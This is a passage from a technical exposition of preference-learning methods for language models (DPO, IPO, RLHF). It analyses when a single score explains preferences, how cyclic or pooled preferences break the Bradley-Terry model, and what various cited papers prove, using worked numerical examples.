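For a proper loss with link g, part of this condition is that the preferences fit a score s(y) for each response, with g(η) = s(y) − s(y′) for every pair. For any three responses, the best margin between the first and third must then equal the best margin between the first and second plus the best margin between the second and third. The table applies this test to the labels in the example, with β = m = 1.

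| Pair | η | Best margin, logistic loss | Best margin, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.731 | 1 | 0.462 |
| Second and third | 0.731 | 1 | 0.462 |
| First and third | 0.881 | 2 | 0.762 |

The logistic margins add up, but the squared-loss margins do not, since 0.462 + 0.462 = 0.924 rather than 0.762. No policy can therefore attain all three squared-loss margins, however flexible the network. The opposite happens when η is 0.7 for neighbours and 0.9 for the outer pair. The squared-loss margins are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up, while the logistic margins are 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, which do not. Whether a dataset is realizable therefore depends on both its labels and the loss.

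The class Π must also contain the policy that these scores define, which is proportional to µ(y)·exp(s(y)). A network that is too small or that stopped training early may not reach it. Bounds on the margin can cause the same failure. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, only allow margins between −R and R. If R were 1.5, the best permitted logistic margins in the example would be 1, 1 and 1.5, so the third would no longer equal the sum of the first two.

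### What a constant base does to the target

The best margins do not depend on the base policy µ, but the policy that attains them does. With the logistic loss, BTL labels and β = 1, Agarwal and colleagues find that log π* equals r + log µ, up to a constant for each prompt. With µ = π_ref, this is the KL-regularised optimum. With a constant µ, the target is proportional to exp(r) for any π_ref, which gives (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) in the example.

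A constant base can work badly for a language model, even though it gives more probability to the best response in the three-response example, because a language model chooses among an enormous number of possible texts, most of them useless. Suppose one good response has a reward of 10 and a million garbled ones each have a reward of 0. With a constant base, the good response has a weight of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 and the garbled ones have a total weight of 1,000,000, so the target policy produces the good response about 2% of the time. If instead µ = π_ref, and π_ref gives the good response a probability of 0.1 and the garbled ones 0.001 in total, the good response becomes about two million times as likely as all the garbled ones together.

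Methods with a constant base therefore keep the policy near sensible text by other means. SLiC-HF and CPO add a cross-entropy term, and SimPO relies on limited training from a good starting point. Agarwal and colleagues note that adding a cross-entropy term towards π_ref amounts to assuming that π* lies near π_ref. This assumption is more plausible when µ = π_ref, because π* then contains π_ref as a factor.

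Their experiment found a small effect in the expected direction. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared its summaries with those of the model before training. With the squared loss, µ = π_ref was consistently better than µ = 1. With the logistic loss, the two choices scored about the same against the starting model, and quality later collapsed under both. Training starts from π_ref and stops long before reaching the minimiser, so the two trained models can differ much less than their targets do.

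### What IPO recovers

In the example, no policy attains the best squared-loss margin on every pair. IPO still has a minimiser, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that it optimises a different reward. They begin with an objective called ΨPO, which uses preference probabilities directly:

maximise E[Ψ(η(y, y′))] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from D_y.

Here Ψ is any non-decreasing function and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. This objective is J with a new reward, the average of Ψ(η(y, y′)) over opponents y′ drawn from D_y. The earlier proof applies unchanged, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(reward/τ). Some later surveys use the name ΨPO for a different objective.

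The choice of Ψ determines the reward. If Ψ is the log-odds function and labels follow BTL, the reward is r(y) minus a constant, and ΨPO has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. IPO takes Ψ to be the identity, so the reward is the Borda score B(y), the average probability that y beats a response drawn from D_y. Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so the policy can change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most a factor of e^(1/τ), however lopsided the preferences are.

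The connection between the Borda score and IPO's loss comes from a least-squares argument. Let s(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that the margin is s(y) − s(y′). Up to a constant, the population loss is

E[(s(y) − s(y′) − m·(2η − 1))²].

The quantity 2η − 1 can vary freely from pair to pair, while the margin must be a difference of two scores. Minimising the loss finds the score differences closest to m·(2η − 1), which is a projection in the geometric sense. Setting the derivative with respect to s(y) to zero gives

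s(y) − s̄ = m·(2B(y) − 1),

where s̄ is the average of s under D_y. The right-hand side appears because the average of η(y, y′) over opponents is B(y). With m = 1/(2τ), it follows that s(y) = B(y)/τ plus a constant, which is the ΨPO solution. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that this minimiser is unique if D_y and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses.

Suppose the comparisons in the example draw each response equally often, and a response compared with itself scores a half. The Borda scores are then 0.704, 0.5 and 0.296. At m = 1, the IPO minimiser has margins of 0.408 between neighbouring responses and 0.816 between the best and the worst. Each margin differs from its best value in the table by 0.054. The policy is (0.32, 0.32, 0.36), so the worst response is still the most likely, even though every margin has the right sign.

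The IPO minimiser differs from DPO's partly because the two losses are scaled differently. With m = 2, which matches the logistic loss at β = 1 for small margins, the IPO minimiser is (0.46, 0.31, 0.23). The remaining difference comes from the Borda score, which compresses large differences in reward.

The Borda score also depends on the opponents. If 80% of the compared responses are the worst one and the other two make up 10% each, the margin between the first and second responses falls from 0.41 to 0.33 at m = 1. Against the worst response, the first wins 88% of comparisons and the second 73%, a gap of 15 points. Against the first or second response, the gap is 23 points, but these opponents are now rare. The DPO minimiser stays the same, because with BTL labels it already attains the best margin on every pair. IPO on a dataset such as UltraFeedback, which includes responses from strong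 and weak models, therefore optimises the win rate against that particular mixture.

The proof assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from D_y. If the dataset contains only the best and worst of several samples, its comparisons no longer match the average that defines B(y), and the formula need not hold.

### The minimax winner

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) takes a more ambitious target than the KL-regularised optimum for r or B from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. This target, the minimax winner, is a policy, possibly randomised, that no other policy beats more than half the time. It is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a response and the judges decide who wins. Such a policy always exists, even when no single response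 beats all the others.

If preferences follow BTL, the policy that always gives the highest-reward response is a minimax winner. In the three-response example, this policy beats DPO's minimiser at β = 1 in 64% of comparisons and IPO's at m = 1 in 71%. Both minimisers do worse because they stay close to π_ref, and lowering β or raising m closes the gap.

Swamy and colleagues construct a case where changing β does not help. It has three responses, a, b and c. Judges prefer a to b 70% of the time, always prefer b to c, and always prefer c to a. These preferences form a cycle, so no reward function can represent them. The unique minimax winner produces a with probability 5/12, b with 5/12 and c with 1/6. Against a, for instance, this policy wins half the comparisons, because its disadvantage when it produces b exactly offsets its advantage when it produces c.

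For two-stage RLHF, they assume a reward model that gives b a score of 1 and the others 0. With a uniform π_ref, the resulting policy produces a and c equally often at every β, and the minimax winner does not. For DPO, they prove that the uniform policy has a lower loss than the minimax winner at every β, so the minimax winner cannot be the minimiser. At β = 1, the losses summed over the three pairs are 2.08 and 2.28. (They give the first value as log 2, which is the loss for one pair.)

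With uniform comparisons and β = 1, DPO's actual minimiser produces a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31. At any β it produces b most often and a least often, whereas the minimax winner produces them equally often. As β shrinks, the policy approaches always answering b, which loses to a in 70% of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues do not analyse IPO, but it has the same defect. Its minimiser also puts b first and a last, because the Borda scores of a, b and c are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5.

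An offline loss has difficulty finding a minimax winner because the dataset fixes the opponents. A minimax winner must win at least half the time on average against every policy, but the loss only measures performance on the pairs in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues reach the minimax winner by sampling responses from the policy in training and rewarding each by its win rate against the policy's other samples. Online IPO, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* introduces, similarly draws both responses in each pair from the current policy. Its minimiser is an equilibrium of the same kind of game with a KL penalty for each player. Both methods need new labels for every round of samples, whereas offline RLHF does not.

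Agarwal and colleagues cite this negative result as the reason for their weaker benchmark. Ideally, they would compare the trained policy with the minimax winner, but no one can prove that an offline method always reaches it. They instead compare the trained policy with π*, the policy that attains the best margin on every pair.

The loss, the base policy and the labels together define π*, so it is not an independent measure of quality. For DPO with BTL labels and µ = π_ref, π* is the KL-regularised optimum, which has its own justification. With a constant base, π* is the policy proportional to exp(r), and a proof that training comes close to it is much less reassuring. For the cycle of a, b and c, π* does not exist, so the guarantee does not apply.

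### Relative and absolute preference

Even the KL-regularised optimum can leave a dispreferred response more likely than the preferred one, as in the example at β = 4. In 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* examined how often this happens in trained models. It measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Unlike the sign of a DPO margin, ranking accuracy is computed without π_ref.

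Open chat models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On one dataset that records the proportion of raters who preferred each response, four such models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. The formula for π_r predicts much higher accuracy, with medians between 93% and 99% over a range of β. Where every rater agreed, the calculation used a proportion just below 1, which makes the target margin very large. If few raters judged each pair, some of the apparent agreement is due to chance and the predicted accuracy is too high.

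In the same study, when a model with 2.8 billion parameters reached its lowest validation loss during DPO training, it correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that π_ref had ranked wrongly. Part of the reason is how far the loss on a pair must fall before its order changes. If π_ref favours the dispreferred response by c in log-probability, the DPO loss on the pair must fall to log(1 + e^(−βc)). For the two translations discussed earlier, c is 7, so at β = 1 the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.0009.

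Higher ranking accuracy did not always mean better responses. GPT-4 judged 500 responses from the model at various stages of training, and the model's win rate at first rose with ranking accuracy. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Long texts also have low probabilities whatever their quality, which lowers ranking accuracy when judges prefer longer answers. The study does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

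Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of misranking. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if, for every pair in the data,

log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] > −(r(y) − r(y′))/β,

where y is the preferred response. The condition means that π_r gives y a higher probability than y′. When π_ref is too strongly against y, they argue, RLHF still converges to π_r but DPO does not.

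The example contradicts the "only if" part. At β = 4 the condition fails for all three pairs. The best logistic margins are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the policy (0.27, 0.32, 0.41) attains all of them. This policy is also the KL-regularised optimum, so DPO and RLHF have the same solution, even though that solution ranks the three responses in the reverse of the judges' order.

The error in Yang and colleagues' proof is that it counts only the labels that favour the preferred response. The proof starts from π_r, raises the probability of the preferred response slightly, and shows that the loss on those labels falls. But when the best and worst responses in the example are compared, 12% of labels favour the worst. Raising the margin from 0.5 to 0.6 at β = 4 lowers the loss on the favourable labels from 0.127 to 0.087, but raises the average over all labels from 0.365 to 0.373. This step also never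 uses the condition on π_ref. If it were valid, it would show that DPO misses π_r even with a good reference policy, which contradicts the "if" part of the theorem.

Their argument applies better to a dataset with a single label per pair, because the DPO loss on such a pair has no finite minimiser, whatever π_ref is. A BTL reward model fitted to the same labels has the same problem, because its loss takes the same values. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less in practice because regularisation keeps the reward model from fitting such labels fully. This difference between the methods does not depend on how π_ref ranks the responses.

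In an appendix, Yang and colleagues consider the objection that RLHF also produces a policy that favours the dispreferred response. They agree, and call this the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. In their view, RLHF is still more transparent, because a developer can trace the problem to an overly strong penalty or a poor reward model and correct it, whereas DPO's loss curve doesn't show that anything is wrong.

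The first half of this reply supports the main point, since both methods reverse the ranking. Lowering β corrects the ranking in DPO as it does in RLHF. In the example, the policy at β = 1 ranks the responses correctly. The remark about loss curves is correct, because the DPO loss depends only on the change from π_ref. A developer can still detect the problem by comparing log π(y) with log π(y′) on held-out pairs, using probabilities that training already computes.

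Yang and colleagues also propose a remedy, constrained preference optimization, which is different from the translation method of Xu and colleagues that is also abbreviated CPO. Their method subtracts an extra amount from the quantity inside DPO's logistic function, so the margin must grow further before the loss becomes small. The extra amount is larger when π_ref gives either response a low probability. The target policy is no longer π_r, because the method is designed to move further from π_ref than the KL penalty alone would allow.

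The method did well in their experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark that reports win rates, a model trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 28.4% of comparisons. A model trained with a simpler correction won only 17.9%. This correction replaces π_ref's preference with a neutral one wherever it favours the wrong response, then trains with the ordinary DPO loss. It removes the misranking that causes the problem according to their theory, so the full method's gain probably comes from something else, such as its larger target margins.

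## What if no single score explains the preferences?

Realizability requires one score per response to explain every comparison, and some preferences fit no such score. The first stage of a two-stage method can use a model that reads two responses together, which can represent any pattern of preferences. However, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that ranking K responses with such a model takes on the order of K² comparisons. It also notes that if a system combines a reward's several dimensions into one number, it still can't represent preferences that no single score fits.

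### Triangles of responses

Let f(y, y′) = log(η/(1 − η)) be the log-odds that judges prefer y to y′, which is β times the best DPO margin. BTL preferences pass the earlier test that the best margins must add up, which can be written as a sum around any three responses:

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0.

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triple, a single score explains the preferences, so it is enough to check responses three at a time. For any fixed response y₀, the score is s(y) = f(y, y₀), because the zero sum for the triple y, y′, y₀ gives f(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′).

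Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl. They measure how far preferences depart from BTL with the triangle-curl I, the average squared curl over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from D_y. They prove that I is zero exactly when some score satisfies the BTL model for almost every pair drawn from D_y.

The triangle-curl also gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable DPO loss. If the policy class can represent any score, the minimum excess loss is at most I/24.

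1. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the predicted log-odds is σ(1 − σ), which never exceeds 1/4. A prediction that misses f by e therefore has an excess loss of at most e²/8.
2. Among all score differences, the closest to f in mean squared error comes from the score s*(y), the average of f(y, y′) over opponents y′ drawn from D_y. The same least-squares argument produced the Borda score for IPO, with 2η − 1 in place of the log-odds.
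3. Let R be the part of f that s* leaves unexplained. Score differences cancel around a triangle, so the curl is the sum of three values of R. Since R averages to zero over either response, the cross terms vanish when we square the sum, and I is three times the mean of R². The mean of R² is thus I/3, and step 1 turns it into I/24.

### A cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. Each log-odds is 0.847, so the curl, their sum around the cycle, is 2.54. The loss is convex in the scores and stays the same when the scores are rotated among A, B and C. If a set of scores minimises the loss, its average over the three rotations therefore does too, and in that average all three scores are equal.

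Equal scores give every pair a predicted probability of 1/2, for a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. The true probabilities would give 0.611, so the excess is 0.082 per pair of different responses. If the dataset draws both responses independently and uniformly, a third of its pairs contain the same response twice and add no excess, so the average excess is 0.055. For the bound, two triples in nine consist of three different responses, so I = (2/9) · 2.54² ≈ 1.44 and I/24 ≈ 0.060.

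With µ = π_ref, equal scores mean that the DPO minimiser is π_ref itself. Every pair has a clear majority, but this policy reflects none of them. It is also less accurate than a policy with tiny margins in the order A, B, C, which gets two of the three majorities right and agrees with 57% of judges on distinct pairs, compared with 50% for equal scores. Minimising the logistic loss maximises accuracy when each margin can vary freely, but not when the margins must come from scores.

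The usual notion of an optimal policy is undefined for general preferences like these. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin instead aim for the von Neumann winner, also called the minimax winner.

### Why a larger model does not help

To show that a better choice of scores could not avoid the error, Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound of δ²I/6. It holds if η and all the probabilities that the policies imply lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. In the cycle, with δ just under 0.3, the bound is 0.022. They use the larger factor δ(1 − δ) in the proof and replace it with δ² only at the end. Keeping δ(1 − δ) raises the bound to 0.050, so the true value of 0.055 lies between 0.050 and the upper bound of 0.060.

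The lower bound weakens quickly when judges are nearly unanimous on some pairs. If η reaches 0.99 for any pair, δ cannot exceed 0.01 and the guaranteed excess falls to I/60,000, or about I/600 with the larger factor. The theorem does not cover unanimous pairs, because their log-odds are infinite.

For neural networks, Wills and colleagues split the error bound into a term that shrinks as the network grows and a term, I/24, that does not. If the network's scores are clipped to a fixed range and η stays away from 0 and 1, the lower bound also applies, so a larger network cannot remove the error. More data cannot remove it either, because the value of I depends on the judges, not the sample. Switching to the squared loss doesn't help, since its best margins are 0.4 at every step around the cycle.

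### A consistent order is not enough

Cycles are the most obvious violation of BTL, but preferences can violate it without a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.6. These preferences are consistent with the order A, B, C, and the log-odds are 0.405 for every pair. BTL would require the log-odds for A over C to be twice as large, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. The curl is therefore 0.405 instead of 0.

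The best neighbouring scores are about 0.27 apart. They imply probabilities of 0.57 for neighbouring responses and 0.63 for A against C, so the fitted model understates two preferences and overstates the third. The excess loss is small, at 0.0022 per distinct pair, or 0.0015 with uniform independent draws, which is almost exactly I/24. Every margin has the right sign, so the policy loses no accuracy. The triangle-curl thus measures excess loss, and whether that loss matters depends on whether the scores still order the responses correctly.

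BTL preferences also satisfy a weaker condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. The example with 0.6 throughout just meets this condition. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models' choices often violate it. The violations were significant for every combination of model and dataset tested, and noise around a single ranking could not explain them. This matters for preference data in which a language model compares pairs directly. UltraFeedback's labels come from total scores instead, so the labels for one prompt cannot form a cycle, even if GPT-4's pairwise choices would have.

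Some developers remove inconsistencies before training. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for cycles and near ties among similar prompts and responses, and corrects or down-weights labels that contradict a trusted reward model. In the developers' checks, the resulting labels agreed with human judgement on 93% of objective and 84% of subjective comparisons, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. However, because the trusted model assigns one score to each response, this correction also removes cycles that reflect real patterns in people's preferences.

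### Winners and losers as the starting point

The analysis so far has assumed a preference probability η and asked whether a score fits it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records instead. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The conditional preference distribution is

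ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)),

the probability that y was the winner, given that the record compares y with y′. When two independent draws and a random judge produce the data, ω equals η. Unlike η, it needs no story about judges, so it is still well defined when someone keeps only the best and worst of five samples.

A BTL score exists exactly when the ratio P(x, y, y′)/P(x, y′, y) can be written as h(y)/h(y′) for some positive function h. One simple way to meet this condition is to generate winners and losers independently, the winner from a distribution p₊ and the loser from p₋. The ratio is then p₊(y)p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′)p₋(y)), so h = p₊/p₋ and the score is

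r(y) = log[p₊(y)/p₋(y)].

For example, if the winners are A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the losers with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the scores are 0.92, 0 and −0.92. In the records, A beats C in 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 86% of their comparisons, which equals σ(1.83), the probability computed from the difference between their unrounded scores.

This formula describes what DPO learns when a developer takes all preferred responses from a strong model and all dispreferred ones from a weak model. The BTL model then fits perfectly, and the score of a response is r = log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models write it. Any habit more common in the strong model raises the score, whether or not a reader would care about it. The DPO minimiser is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), which equals π_ref · (p₊/p₋)^(1/β). If the dispreferred responses come from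 π_ref and β = 1, the π_ref factors cancel and DPO reproduces p₊. At β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so the policy favours whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the dispreferred ones far more strongly than p₊ does.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If ω fits a BTL model, then some process with independent winners and losers has the same ω, but the actual data need not come from such a process. For example, a dataset that compares only A with B fits BTL whatever its labels, even though the winner determines the loser. A failed independence test therefore doesn't prove that BTL fits badly, which limits their suggestion that developers could check BTL by testing for independence. BTL is still suspect, as they say, when somebody produced each preferred response by editing the dispreferred one, because the two are then clearly dependent.

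Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, had earlier reached a similar result by assuming that an annotator has an implicit distribution p* over responses and picks y over y′ with probability p*(y)/(p*(y) + p*(y′)). This is BTL with score log p*, so fitting a reward recovers log p* up to a constant. A policy trained with the logistic loss, a constant base and β = 1 then equals p*.

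### What training recovers when BTL fails

For a BTL score r, Pukdee and colleagues show that the population loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of

E[KL(ω ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′)))],

where the average is over pairs, weighted by how often the dataset compares them. Training is therefore a projection. It finds the BTL model closest to the recorded preferences, and it counts a pair that appears ten times as often ten times as much.

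The weights do not matter when one score fits every pair, but otherwise they can determine which response scores highest. In the cycle with probabilities of 0.7, suppose A and B each make up 8/17 of the responses and C makes up 1/17. Of the comparisons between different responses, 80% are then A against B, 10% are A against C and 10% are B against C. The best-fitting scores put A above B by 0.68, with C halfway between. If B and C are the common responses instead, and the judges' preferences stay the same, B scores highest, A is in the middle and C scores lowest.

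Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on synthetic data by altering a set of BTL preferences so that they no longer fitted BTL but kept the same closest BTL score. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the error in the fitted scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 with the original preferences and from 0.25 to 0.07 with the altered ones. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 with the original preferences, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 with the altered ones. So training found the right projection in both cases, and the larger remaining error in the probabilities with the altered preferences came from the distance between the projection and those preferences.

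### Margin and connectivity

A dataset can also make a correct score hard to learn. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that affect this, margin and connectivity. The margin is the difference between the scores of two responses. If the error in an estimated margin is smaller than the true margin, the two responses are ranked correctly. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs separate candidate scores. For two scores, it compares the mean squared difference between their margins on the compared pairs with the variance of their difference over the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first quantity to the second over all pairs of scores in the model class. When it is low, two scores can nearly agree on every comparison in the data and still disagree about the test responses.

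If the model class contains the true score, the theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold k, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a margin of k or more, minus a term that is proportional to 1/(k² · connectivity) and shrinks with more data.

They checked both factors on a toy problem with 16 items, whose true scores came from a small neural network. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order enlarged the smallest margins and raised accuracy, especially with few comparisons and on the pairs that had been closest. To vary connectivity, they varied how strongly the choice of losers favoured high or low scores. A strong bias in either direction gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

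They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback prompts. Each model was a linear layer on top of fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

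Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a good dataset needs both high connectivity and large margins, since SHP has the highest connectivity but performs worse than UltraFeedback, which has larger margins. Four datasets are few for this conclusion, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test. The two measures also don't fully account for accuracy. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, yet slightly lower accuracy. The test labels came from another reward model, so the experiment could not reveal any failure of BTL itself.

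### Annotators who disagree

Pooling different people's preferences is the most natural way to get preferences that no single score explains. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. Three people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

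Pooled preferences can violate BTL even without such conflict. Suppose half the judges follow BTL with scores of 3, 0 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half follow it with scores of 0, 0 and −3. The two groups never favour opposite sides of a pair. Pooled together, 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 95% prefer A to C. Under BTL, the first two figures would imply that only 88% prefer A to C. The log-odds do not add up because an average of logistic functions is not generally a logistic function.

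Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much pooling users' preferences can lower their average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(κ · (u(y) − u(y′))). The parameter κ sets how reliably users choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it produces. In their setting, DPO is equivalent to two-stage RLHF, so the results apply to both.

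Some distortion is unavoidable if each user labels a single pair. Take κ = 5 and suppose that 2.5% of users give response A a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 97.5% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. The few strong preferences for A balance the many weak ones against it, so users split evenly on every pair. A's average utility is 0.025 and that of any other response is 0.010, but the dataset cannot reveal this difference because every label is effectively a coin flip. Generalising the example, Gölz and colleagues show that, with many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)), or 2.5 at κ = 5.

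The pooled preferences in this example fit BTL perfectly, with equal scores and a triangle-curl of zero. Passing the triangle test shows that a score reproduces the pooled votes, but not that maximising this score serves the people who cast them.

Without a KL penalty, RLHF and DPO choose the response with the highest Borda score, and their distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable distortion. At κ = 5, this bound is 6.4. If the KL divergence from π_ref is limited, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially in κ. Three responses are enough to construct such a case, and the example below uses κ = 5.

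- A majority of 97% give A, B and C utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% give them 0, 1 and 0. The average utility is 0.19 for A and 0.03 for B.
- In direct comparison, 71% of users prefer A to B. But the dataset contains C 200 times as often as A or B, so nearly all comparisons of A and B are against C.
- Against C, B wins 3.6% of the time and A only 3.2%, because the users who like B like it a great deal. The fitted score of B ends up 0.05 above that of A.
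- π_ref almost never produces C and splits its probability evenly between A and B. A KL limit of log 2 allows the policy to move entirely to one of these two but leaves C out of reach.

The policy moves to B, where its average utility is about a sixth of what it would be at A. This happens because of the weighting in Pukdee and colleagues' projection. No score fits all three pairs, so training gives a poor fit to the pair that is rarely compared in the data, which is the one pair that matters for the policy's choice.

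This example depends on a comparison distribution very different from π_ref. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can also occur when the two distributions are the same, as in the original account of DPO. They show that a method based on the minimax winner attains the lowest possible distortion for any comparison distribution, but it uses the win rate of every pair of responses, which no dataset of texts can supply.

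Knowing who gave each label would help, because *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the policy with the best average reward cannot be learned from anonymous labels.

If there are more than three types of user and each follows BTL, any loss that recovers this policy must discard the records on which the types disagree, even when every record comes with the fullest information about its annotators. An indirect method is to fit a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards and relabel the pairs before training the policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that inferring the types from anonymous data requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise comparisons are not enough.

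### Finer distinctions between responses

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses reward models that score a response through a list of features, so that responses with the same features get the same score. The excess loss splits exactly into two terms. The embedding loss measures the preferences that disappear because the features merge different responses, and the agreement cost measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any score. Finer features shrink the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, because they expose cycles that the merging had hidden. The paper extends the result to DPO.

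Their example is a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3. If the features merge the first and third responses, those two beat the second with an average probability of 1/2, so the embedding loss is 0.057 per distinct pair and the agreement cost is zero. If the features separate all three responses, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the total is the same in both cases.

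Dong and colleagues conclude that features of intermediate detail can work better than the coarsest or the finest, but this does not follow from splitting the loss into two terms. In their theory, each set of features refines the previous one, so any score that the coarser features allow is also available with the finer ones, and the lowest achievable total can never rise. In their experiments on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and the total was often lowest in the middle. Any rise in the total must come from something else, such as scores that were not fully optimised. The results are therefore weaker evidence for avoiding finer features than for the claim that finer features reveal more inconsistency.

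### Flipped labels and ties

Labelling errors can make observed preferences violate BTL even when the underlying preferences follow it. If each label flips with probability ε, a true preference probability η is observed as (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η). For three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0 and ε = 0.1, the probability of preferring the higher-scored response falls from 0.73 to 0.68 for each adjacent pair, and from 0.88 to 0.80 for the first and last. The log-odds are then 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42, so the curl is 0.78 + 0.78 − 1.42 = 0.14, whereas BTL requires it to be zero.

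Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, put the flips into the loss. Let p be the probability that the policy implies for the recorded label. DPO's loss is −log p, and theirs is −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]. The difference is clearest in how hard each loss pushes on the margin:

- DPO pushes in proportion to 1 − p.
- cDPO, an earlier correction, pushes in proportion to 1 − p − ε, so it stops at p = 1 − ε. This keeps the margin finite even for a pair with one label.
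- rDPO, another earlier correction, adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's push. This removes the bias on average, but for a pair with one label the push never fades.
- The new loss multiplies DPO's push by (1 − 2ε)p/((1 − 2ε)p + ε). At ε = 0.1, a label with p = 0.01 gets about 7% of the push it would get from DPO, so a confident policy largely ignores labels that contradict it.

The two earlier corrections use one flip rate for the whole dataset. The new method estimates ε for each record from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the policy and the policy's own margin. But the flip rate cannot be determined from a single pair's preference data. An observed preference of 60% is compatible with η = 0.6 and no flips, or with η = 0.625 and ε = 0.1. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on whether those features predict flips.

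Ties raise a different problem, because a binary label cannot record them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces BTL with two older models that include a tie probability. In the Rao-Kupper model, with score difference d and a constant α > 0, the first response wins with probability σ(d − α), the second wins with probability σ(−d − α), and they tie with the remaining probability. At α = 0.5, two responses with equal scores tie 24% of the time. The negative log-probability of a tie is smallest at d = 0, so training on a recorded tie pulls the two scores together.

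*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". It divides the line of possible score differences into one interval per grade, including a middle one for "about equal", and learns the boundaries from the data. With only three grades and symmetric boundaries, the probabilities are those of the Rao-Kupper model. On held-out data, the paper's reward models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. Both approaches extract more information from each comparison, but they still give every response a single score, so, like DPO, they cannot represent the cycle of A, B and C.

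## What if the policy class cannot represent the solution?

Realizability can fail because of the policy class even when a single score explains the preferences. If labels follow BTL with a true reward r and the data are unlimited, the KL-regularised optimum attains DPO's best margin on every pair, but training can find it only if the network can represent it. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs, so for most reward functions no setting of the parameters produces the optimum exactly.

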